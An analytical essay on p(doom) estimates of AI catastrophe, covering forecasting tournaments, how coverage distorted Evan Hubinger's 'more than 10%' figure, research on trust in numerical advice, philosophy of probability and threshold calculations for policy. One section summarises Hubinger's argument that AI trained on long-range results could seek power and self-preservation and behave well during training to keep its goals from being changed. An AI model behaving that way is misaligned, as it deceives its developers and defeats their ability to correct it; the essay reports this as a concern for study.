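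The two sides also trusted different people. The concerned group's median estimate would have fallen to 6% if at least three of five named researchers, one of them Christiano, halved their own estimates by 2030, and risen to about 32% if they did not. The median sceptic's estimate would not have changed. A rise in other superforecasters' estimates would have influenced the sceptics most. They probably meant that people whose judgment they trusted would have had a good reason to change their minds, not that they would simply copy their peers.

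The study can't show whether numbers helped or hindered agreement, because no comparison group had the same discussions without them. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, and less committed people might have changed their estimates more. Still, the participants remained about 20 percentage points apart despite having every advantage that Hickman and Karger hope numbers will bring, including a shared definition, explicit estimates and a list of events that would change their minds.

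They sometimes agreed on what should be done even when their estimates differed. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", using the same words that Christiano later used for a risk near 50%. Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

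## Whether numbers lend unearned authority

A stated probability can show critics where to object, but it can also make a guess look like a finding. Most probabilities people meet in ordinary life come from data. Insurers, for example, base a driver's premium on the accidents of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this experience gives people a strong bias towards risks expressed as numbers, which seem better founded than risks described in words. If they are right, someone who guesses that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone gets some of the trust that insurers and weather forecasters have earned.

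A probability can deserve trust even if nobody has seen the event it describes. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of very large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI catastrophe, and a listener can't tell from a bare percentage whether it rests on such a model.

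Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, so a percentage can't make every claim believable. A percentage probably adds the most credibility when an expert makes a claim that already seems possible, as when an AI researcher warns about AI.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist but put the risk at 15%. They write that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a threshold near 0.015%, or one in 6,700. People who heard only "optimist" or only "15%" would have formed opposite impressions of her view.

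This is better evidence that people interpret numbers in different ways than that they trust numbers too much. Khan's 15% bewildered experts, who did not defer to it. The college graduates seem to have had similar trouble connecting a number with a feeling, since their median estimate fell sharply when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

### Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Evan Hubinger's statement of September 2026 shows how a personal estimate can become a headline. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people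 acts as its developers intend. Maxwell (2026) printed his post in full under the title *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

Coxon's deadline was about 2030, with no probability attached, and Hubinger's was September 2036, but several reports merged them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both posts accurately, but opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) repeated this as a warning about death "before the decade is over". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" in the line under its headline, although its first paragraph used Hubinger's wording. The headline of Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob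 Coxon* (2026) made the largest change by attributing Hubinger's probability to Coxon.

Moving the deadline earlier makes the claim much stronger. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so a reader who attaches the 10% to 2030 will more than double the risk Hubinger described. The difference is larger if most of the risk comes late in the decade, after someone has built superintelligence.

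Other reports dropped the signs that this was one man's opinion. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out both "personally" and the deadline. Fox Business published McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, with a page title in which the official "admits" the danger, though people normally use that verb for facts. Tom's Hardware called the statement a "revelation" and joked that the probability was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs, which bookmakers can estimate from many seasons of football.

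Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and her opening paragraph added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) used "Soon" in its headline in place of both the number and the deadline.

These examples can't show how common such changes were, and some reporters avoided them. Fortune (2026) kept both "I personally think" and the deadline. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, although Hubinger had not shown any calculation.

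### The reasons behind the figure

Hubinger did give some reasons. He wrote that the risk from present models was low, but that he worried about AI using its abilities to build smarter versions of itself, which "is happening faster than we thought", as Gaydio reported. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such systems might wipe out humanity. He also did not explain how he got from these worries to 10%.

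He had explained himself at much greater length in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. In it he judges current models fairly well aligned but argues that the hardest problems have not arrived yet. He worries most about AI trained to pursue goals over long periods, for instance by running a business. Companies will want such AI for commercial reasons and will train it by rewarding results. Money, influence and self-preservation help with almost any long-range goal, so this training favours systems that seek them. A system with harmful goals would then have a reason to behave well during training, because its developers would otherwise change those goals. Since the training rewards only results, it could not correct a system that produced good results for bad reasons.

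In early 2024 Hubinger had given probabilities that each of three problems would prove catastrophic. He revised one of them in the essay.

| Problem | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text is enough to give it harmful goals | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training by reward brings out a harmful character that the model can imitate | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Rewarding results on long-range tasks produces a system that seeks power | 20–25% | no new figure, but still his main concern |

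He lowered the first estimate because much larger models had continued to behave like predictors of text, without goals of their own, as he and his co-authors had argued they would. Defenders of numerical estimates hope that writing down a probability will make people disciplined about revising it in this way when evidence comes in.

The figure in Hubinger's post still can't be derived from the essay. If the two unrevised estimates still hold and the problems are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is between 29% and 39%. That is consistent with "more than 10%", but the essay sets no deadline, and a catastrophic problem might not kill everyone. Critics can dispute Hubinger's account of long-range training, but they can't check how he got from it to his public figure.

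His comments soon reached politicians. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, who had served in Keir Starmer's government in Britain, cited them in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. The comments also included the statement that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, so the letter is not clear evidence that the percentage persuaded anyone.

### How critics answered

Shendruk called the number "a hunch with a percent sign". She wrote that it sounds scientific and so gives authority to an otherwise wild claim, when readers are actually relying on an expert's reputation. She thinks that a better method would not help, because there are no data to put into it, and that averaging many such guesses only produces another guess.

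Shendruk is right that Hubinger had not measured anything, but she goes too far in claiming that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. The experts in the 2022 tournament clearly beat the educated public on the questions that now have answers. Nobody knows whether this advantage extends to forecasts of extinction, but she can't assume that it doesn't.

She also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as a fraud in which criminals used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford similarly worries about distraction from other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophic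 risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, so months of coverage could have a different effect, especially on politicians with limited time.

Harford mainly asks what such forecasts are for. He writes that people often make predictions as small talk or to attract attention, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI, and the mainframe example suggests he would doubt the usefulness of even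 an accurate figure.

Some critics focused more on the company than on the number. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treated the posts as a confession by people who were building a weapon and had no interest in stopping. According to PinkNews, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock-market debuts. The timing fits her suspicion, since Anthropic was weeks from a public offering. But Hubinger had described much the same worries about a year earlier, to his colleagues rather than the public.

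### How listeners treat numerical advice

Psychologists have partly tested whether numbers lend unearned authority, though on much easier questions than human extinction. In *Show Me the Numbers*, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed participants other people's numerical estimates, some round and some precise. Participants thought the people who gave precise estimates were more confident, and preferred their advice. A speaker can therefore seem more confident by giving a more precise number, whether or not she knows more.

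This finding applies poorly to the most famous p(doom) figures, because "more than 10%" and "10–20%" are round numbers. It applies better to the forum author's 17.42% and to the 99.99% that Scribner attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The superforecasters' 0.38% also looks exact, but it is the median of many guesses, and any percentage below 1% needs decimals.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* whether advisers lose credibility by admitting uncertainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast uncertain events such as sports results, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a probability or a range, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When they had to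 choose, they more often picked an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who presented the outcome as certain.

This result means that an honest forecaster doesn't need to feign certainty, but it also suggests that a percentage might help someone who has very little to go on. They would lose credibility by saying "I'm not sure" but might not by saying "10%". Gaertig and Simmons did not test this, which would require telling participants that an adviser's number had no basis.

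Geoffrey Hinton has put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10–20% and has also said that such estimates are wild guesses. Scribner printed both, but Axios' article on the extinction debate gave only the range.

Listeners correct for overconfidence when they can see mistakes. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses' testimony. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first, but an error reduced a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. A witness who had admitted doubt could then seem more credible than one who had not. People apparently judged whether each witness's confidence matched what the witness knew.

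This correction depends on visible errors, and forecasts of extinction produce few of them. Hubinger's figure can't be visibly wrong before 2036, and probably not even then. People who state a p(doom) still don't necessarily get more credibility than they deserve, because listeners may distrust an untested speaker from the start and can notice errors in the same person's other claims, such as predictions about next year's AI systems. But if a confident tone does make an estimate of catastrophe more believable, the speaker will rarely lose that advantage by being visibly wrong. The same is true of confident reassurances for as long as no catastrophe occurs.

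### Figures as signs of allegiance

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people in the AI safety community state a high p(doom) partly to show their identity and commitment to the cause. They offer no direct evidence for this, though they recommend a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that describes how closely the community's research and social life are connected. People in a close community can still hold sincere beliefs.

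Estimates vary with community membership. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, and were more worried about AI. Worried people may be more likely to join such a community, or members may persuade one another. Either could explain the difference without signalling, in which people state higher numbers than they believe to fit in.

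People who exaggerate for an audience should do it less when nobody can connect them with their answers. Yet estimates of 10% or more were common in the AI Impacts survey, which did not publish answers under respondents' names. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. Outsiders can't check either claim, and even in private a junior researcher might exaggerate to impress colleagues. Still, this evidence counts somewhat against the idea that high figures are mainly for show.

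There is better evidence that people defer to their own side. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side expected to change its estimates mainly in response to people it already trusted. Such deference can make a group's estimates cluster even if everyone in it is sincere.

An experiment could distinguish deference from display. Researchers could ask members of one community for their estimates and tell a random half that colleagues would see their answers with names attached. Higher figures from that half would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

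### Figures near zero

The same standards apply to people who think the risk is negligible. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls estimating annihilation "useless", but in the same article he puts the probability of complete extinction "as being so low it isn't worth discussing". That is also an estimate, and quite a strong one, since a 1% chance that everyone dies would surely be worth discussing.

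Lambert argues that AI's abilities are very uneven and that people remain a bottleneck in building new models, so using AI to improve AI will speed up progress less than company insiders expect. If he is right, the danger may arrive later or be easier to manage, but his reasons, like Hubinger's, don't determine a particular probability.

Lambert can also be accused of allegiance. He supports open models, which anybody can download and run, and fears severe restrictions on their development. He writes that people at the leading companies work with "religious energy", and cites common agreement among his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic as support. Agreement among friends is no better as evidence when the friends are sceptics. None of this shows that Lambert is insincere, just as Hubinger's employer and colleagues don't show that Hubinger is.

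Other low estimates have the same weakness. Yann LeCun says any guess is a wild one, according to Scribner, but he also ranks AI doom as much less likely than nuclear war, which requires a guess about both. David Thorstad's 0.00002% for Joe Carlsmith's argument is one in five million, and nobody has data that could distinguish this from one in fifty thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote why they focus on overestimates. They argue that high estimates would lead governments to restrict people's freedom, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. This may be a reasonable rule about who should argue for a new policy, but it doesn't make a low estimate better founded. Their own threshold for optimism, about 0.015%, is based on no more data than Khan's 15%.

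### Warnings without numbers

Defenders of p(doom) can reply that speakers rarely pretend to have measured anything. Listeners can tell that an estimate is rough from a round number, a range or the words "I personally think". Hubinger used both a round number and those words in one sentence. Inside AI companies, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders are more likely to hear a safety warning, and Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. But people would expect Boeing's estimate to rest on tests and decades of flights, which would give it an authority that Hubinger's number lacks.

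This defence protects the speaker more than the audience. Hubinger said his figure was a personal guess, but some headline writers left that out. He could hardly have prevented this, although giving a number made the headlines easier to write.

Without a number, people would still rely on reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, though they strongly disagree with it. The statement is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability or argument. It attracted attention because Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies had signed it.

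Coxon's resignation post had no percentage either, and it drew more than 110 million views. Axios called the insiders' warnings vague and impossible to validate, but said it seemed reckless not to take them seriously, because these people see models the public doesn't. That is a reason to trust the insiders, and it would be just as strong or weak if Hubinger had never mentioned 10%. Newport's reassurance also depends partly on who he is. Without stating his confidence, he writes that he, like many computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley, doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

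Speakers who avoid definite claims may even keep their credibility longer. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their overconfidence with people who showed it only in their manner. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. Once observers learned how everyone had performed, they thought less of those who had made confident statements than of the cautious people, but they still preferred those who had only looked confident to the cautious ones. These were ordinary tasks with known results, so the comparison with p(doom) is loose. But someone who calls AI doom "a serious danger" or "science fiction" has less to retract in 2036 than Hubinger, who published a number and a deadline.

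## Acting on a probability that cannot be checked

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait until 2036 to see whether Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" was reasonable. Many decisions have to be made before the facts are known. Bradley, in a philosophy thesis at the London School of Economics, gives the example of engineers, who must design flood defences before they know what floods will come. Engineers have records of earlier floods, but an official who worries about AI catastrophe has only people's estimates, and some critics doubt that such an event has a probability at all.

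### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Probability often means a frequency. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can confirm this by drawing many times. AI catastrophe has no probability under this definition, because nobody can repeat it.

Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which bets can reveal. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, imagine letting someone choose between two bets for the same prize. She can bet that a certain foreign leader will lose office this year, or that an experimenter will draw a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. If she prefers the marbles, she must think the leader has at most a 30% chance of losing office. The experimenter can then change the number of red marbles until she doesn't mind which bet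 she takes. The share of red marbles is then her probability that the leader will lose office.

The betting method works for events that happen only once, but nobody could collect the prize on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A loan avoids this problem. Suppose someone borrows $100 today and repays it with interest in ten years if humanity still exists. At an interest rate of 4%, a borrower who sees no risk of extinction would promise to repay about $148. A borrower who gives extinction a 1% chance should accept a repayment of up to $150, or 4.1% a year, and one who gives it a 10% chance should accept up to $164, or 5.1% a year. Borrowers' rates differ by more than that for ordinary reasons, such as how badly they need the money, so bets are a poor way to measure someone's p(doom), though they are useful for explaining what the figure means.

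Bets also show why a person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a woman gives an AI takeover a 20% chance and no takeover a 90% chance. She should be willing to pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if AI takes over, and $90 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $110 and gets back $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *Cooking the Dutch Books* explains that people who break the rules of probability expose themselves to sure losses of this kind.

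She can fix the problem by lowering her 90% to 80% or her 20% to 10%. The rules don't favour either correction. David Thorstad's 0.00002% for Joe Carlsmith's argument is coherent if he gives the alternative 99.99998%, and Nate Soares's 77% is coherent if he gives the alternative 23%. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that decision theory can make people consistent but can't ensure that they choose correctly. Accuracy is different from coherence because it depends on how close a probability comes to the truth. An EA Forum page on degrees of belief gives the example that, if the sky is blue, someone who gave this a 30% chance was more accurate than someone who gave it 20%, though neither was close.

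### Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events, including AI catastrophe, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Critics often object that a percentage implies knowledge the speaker lacks. Alexander replies with three cases: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The right probability of heads is 50% in all three, although we know far more about the fair coin. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that listeners can ask how much evidence supports it.

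Alexander's main argument uses the forecasting group Samotsvety as an example. Suppose the group gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached. Samotsvety is well calibrated, other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and the figure rises or falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on the figure would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander writes that anyone who still refuses to call it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He gives 20% as his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

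Alexander's 20% estimate lacks most of what made the 17% estimate useful. Nobody can check his calibration on events like AI extinction, and good forecasters disagree. Six members of Samotsvety gave probabilities from 1% to 40% for an AI disaster much smaller than extinction. Alexander can still revise his estimate in response to news, and it states his belief more clearly than "fairly unlikely" would. But his argument about the trader gives other people no reason to act on the estimate.

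Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections. He adds that someone who knew nothing about the danger should say 50%, and that most people find this absurd because they do know something, such as that new technologies have never destroyed the world. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* disputes all five arguments in his essay. A standard objection to starting from 50% is that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. If they are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", each gets a half, but splitting the second into "AI kills some people" and "AI kills nobody" gives each of the three a third.

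He also defends quoting experts' figures in an argument. He compares saying that Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because both statements direct listeners to experts' reasons. This is fair, but climatologists overwhelmingly agree. Someone who looks into AI researchers' figures will find good researchers with opposing reasons and will have to judge between them.

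### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think that weak evidence calls for a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a temperature rise of more than four degrees by 2080. If a probability of 0.75 seems reasonable, it is hard to say why 0.7497 would be wrong. Supporters of imprecise probabilities therefore represent a person's beliefs by a whole set of probabilities. The entry compares this set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion and whose collective opinion is the person's belief. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued as early as 1921 that people can't put a number on every probability.

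An experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg makes the idea of holding a range of probabilities, instead of an exact one, more attractive. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had exact probabilities, the first choice would mean that they thought red more likely than blue, and the second would mean the opposite. But if they think only that the chance of blue is somewhere between zero and two-thirds, both choices make sense as ways to avoid unknown odds.

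Friedman and Zeckhauser think this dislike of unknown odds is a mistake. They argue that, for someone choosing between actions, a range always implies a single number. If an analyst thinks 40% and 80% are equally plausible, she should act as if the probability is 60%. If she finds 80% twice as credible as 40%, she should act on 67%. Their main example is the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him differing estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Four of these estimates, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average 69%, but Obama concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty and complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion".

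Averaging is harder when the range is very wide. Suppose an official believes only that the risk of AI catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 20%. If she treats every value in the range as equally likely, the average is about 10%. If she instead spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the risk is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 3.8%. Either approach could be described as having no opinion about where in the range the risk lies. Friedman and Zeckhauser would tell her to weight each value by its credibility, but a supporter of ranges would reply that she has no evidence for choosing the weights.

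The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that people who insist on exact preferences in such cases are not "giving evidence its due". He distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. Making one of two policies slightly cheaper will settle the matter for an official who is indifferent between them, but not for one who is undecided because the risk could be 0.1% or 20%. Many people seem to be undecided about AI in this way, but an undecided official still has to decide, because adopting neither policy is in effect a choice to leave things as they are.

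### Probability and confidence

An official who accepts a single number will still want to know what supports it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates a probability from the confidence people can have in it, and divides that confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate would probably change with more information. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful polling shows a close race, or because she hasn't looked at the race at all. The probability is the same in both cases, but in the second a day's work could change it a lot.

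Two presidents' decisions show why it matters whether waiting would bring more information. In 2007 George W. Bush learned that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. His analysts were almost certain that it was for weapons, but they reported low confidence because they could find no other parts of a weapons programme. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. It was years away from producing material for a bomb, so he had time to learn more. Obama's advisers were less certain that they had found bin Laden, and at first Obama also asked for more information. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to get it, and bin Laden might have moved if they waited. Obama ordered the raid, even though his probability was lower than Bush's had been.

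Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College short descriptions of decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They varied the probability, for example between 60% and 75%, and each part of confidence. All three parts of confidence affected how the participants judged the decisions. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show how much the distinctions would matter under real pressure.

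Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that P(doom) figures do badly on the first two parts. The evidence leaves much of the estimate to each person's starting assumptions, and reasonable people disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

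Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss the third part, which is less clear. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the best question anyone found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and worried participants by 2030. If that is typical, an official who delays a decision in order to commission more forecasts will learn very little. She might learn more from tests of new AI systems, though people could still disagree about what the results mean. Waiting also has a downside if the danger grows in the meantime. These points weaken the case for delay, but they don't determine which policy she should choose.

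Friedman suggested in a WUSF (2014) radio interview that advisers could have told Obama that the chance was 65%, that individual estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, and that after nine months and about 40 reviews the estimate was unlikely to improve. An adviser on AI could similarly say that the median expert in 2022 gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, that the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% while the median superforecaster said 0.38%, and that more debate among the same people would probably change little. This is longer than "3%", but much harder to mistake for a measurement.

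### Working back from the decision

An official can also avoid choosing a probability and ask how high it would have to be to justify a given policy. Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth, and she values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The policy pays for itself if:

probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $50 billion

This is true whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below this threshold and the experts' 3% is above it, so the result depends on which median is used. If the same policy costs $5 billion, the threshold drops to 0.05%, which both medians exceed. The table also includes a hypothetical freeze on AI development that costs $1 trillion and halves the risk.

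| Policy | Threshold | Net benefit if the risk is 0.38% | Net benefit if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $5 billion, cuts the risk by a tenth | 0.05% | $33 billion | $295 billion |
| Costs $50 billion, cuts the risk by a tenth | 0.5% | −$12 billion | $250 billion |
| Costs $1 trillion, halves the risk | 2% | −$810 billion | $500 billion |

Adopting the $50 billion policy would waste $12 billion if the superforecasters are right, while rejecting it would forgo $250 billion if the experts are. An official who averages the two medians should therefore adopt it if she gives the experts a weight of at least 5%. She would need to give them about 62% to justify the freeze. At $5 billion, adoption is worthwhile on either median, but a few people would still object, and a superforecaster who puts the risk at zero would object at any price.

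These results depend on several assumptions that are as uncertain as p(doom). A loss of $100 trillion is only $12,500 for each of 8 billion people. At the $2.2 million per death that the Automated AI Risk Outlook uses, the threshold for the $50 billion policy falls from 0.5% to about 0.003%, well below both medians. If the catastrophe would instead come in 50 years and the official discounts future losses by 3% a year, the 0.5% threshold rises to about 2.2%.

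Narayanan and Kapoor warn against deciding solely by the size of the possible loss. Some people count all the humans who might ever live, which makes extinction almost infinitely bad. The probability needed to justify nearly any sacrifice then falls almost to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. They add that even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development.

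The assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth may be the weakest. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold rises to 5%, and if it makes AI more dangerous, no probability can justify it. The example also assumes that the policy has no other benefits or drawbacks, and that the money would not do more good elsewhere.

A calculation can depend on p(doom) even if p(doom) doesn't appear in it. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's decision to leave mathematical research for AI safety and set up an institute for mathematicians to work on it. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, meaning 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × 8 billion people). If the risk is 3%, they would have to remove a thirtieth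 of it, but if it is 0.38%, they would have to remove more than a quarter. If it is below 0.1%, a reduction that large is impossible.

Gowers, a mathematician, agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were high. Joining a panel is a small commitment, so it is reasonable under a wide range of estimates. He would need much stronger reasons to support an international ban.

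### What governments owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a threshold calculation leaves out a political problem. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anybody a reason, because people can decline the bet, but a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. In a liberal democracy, they argue, a government should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans companies from publishing AI models that anyone can download. Much of the harm would fall on researchers and small firms that depend on such models, and "experts think the risk is 3%" would give them no reasoning to examine.

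They don't object to forecasters publishing or to companies using the forecasts in their own decisions. They ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for this. They think governments should ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers, and should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

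A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader also thought that policies should do some good whether the risk is high or negligible.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument supports this reply, because a government can't avoid relying on probabilities by doing nothing. If it rejects the $50 billion policy and accepts the other figures in the example, it is acting as if the risk is below 0.5%. It may have a different reason, such as a belief that the policy would not work, but then it has to defend that belief too.

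Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Similarly, a jury may not convict someone just because guilt seems likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people think it wrong for a government to harm anyone without concrete evidence, however probable the benefit.

The principle is strongest against bans and weaker against spending, because governments regularly spend money on contested judgments about the future, as when they buy weapons for wars that may never happen. How the principle applies is also less clear when the companies' activity may endanger other people. A ban restricts an AI company, but without one the company may expose people to a risk they never accepted. Reasonable people can reject both the belief that this risk is negligible and the belief that it is 10%.

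Their test for policies is also stricter than it first appears. The $5 billion policy is worth its cost at both tournament medians, but the money is wasted if the risk is negligible and the policy has no other benefits, just as money spent on fire insurance is wasted if the house never burns. Protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers would pass their test, because it is useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. A government that adopted only policies that pass would never pay specifically for protection against AI catastrophe, which is sensible only if it is already fairly sure that the risk is small.

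### Official reports

Official assessments of other dangers often give probabilities. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, guidelines for US intelligence analysts tie phrases such as "likely" to percentages and call for a separate statement of confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to judge both the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. According to *Ways of describing the "trustworthiness" of probabilities*, the panel's third assessment report gave a range for future temperatures without giving the probability that they would stay within it, and its fourth report added probabilities.

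The first International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, was more cautious about AI. It gave no probability of its own that people would lose control of AI, and instead described how experts disagreed. Some thought this implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Bengio has personally put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, so the omission did not reflect a belief that nobody can give a figure. An official body may reasonably hold itself to a higher standard than one scientist in an interview. But readers can take a phrase like "modestly likely" to mean very different probabilities, as Sherman Kent's colleagues discovered.

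### The November 2026 lawsuit

In November 2026, four nonprofits cited company leaders' personal estimates in a San Francisco lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being, and says that, unfortunately, they "are not wrong."

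The only such probability in the complaint's opening pages is Dario Amodei's 25%, which was not an estimate of extinction. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Amodei also gave a 75% chance that AI goes well, which the complaint's paragraph about him leaves out.

The other warnings in the opening have no numbers. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He seems to have been at least partly joking, though he also wrote that year that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to human existence. The complaint quotes Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites a stock-market filing from that week, where Anthropic warned that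 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

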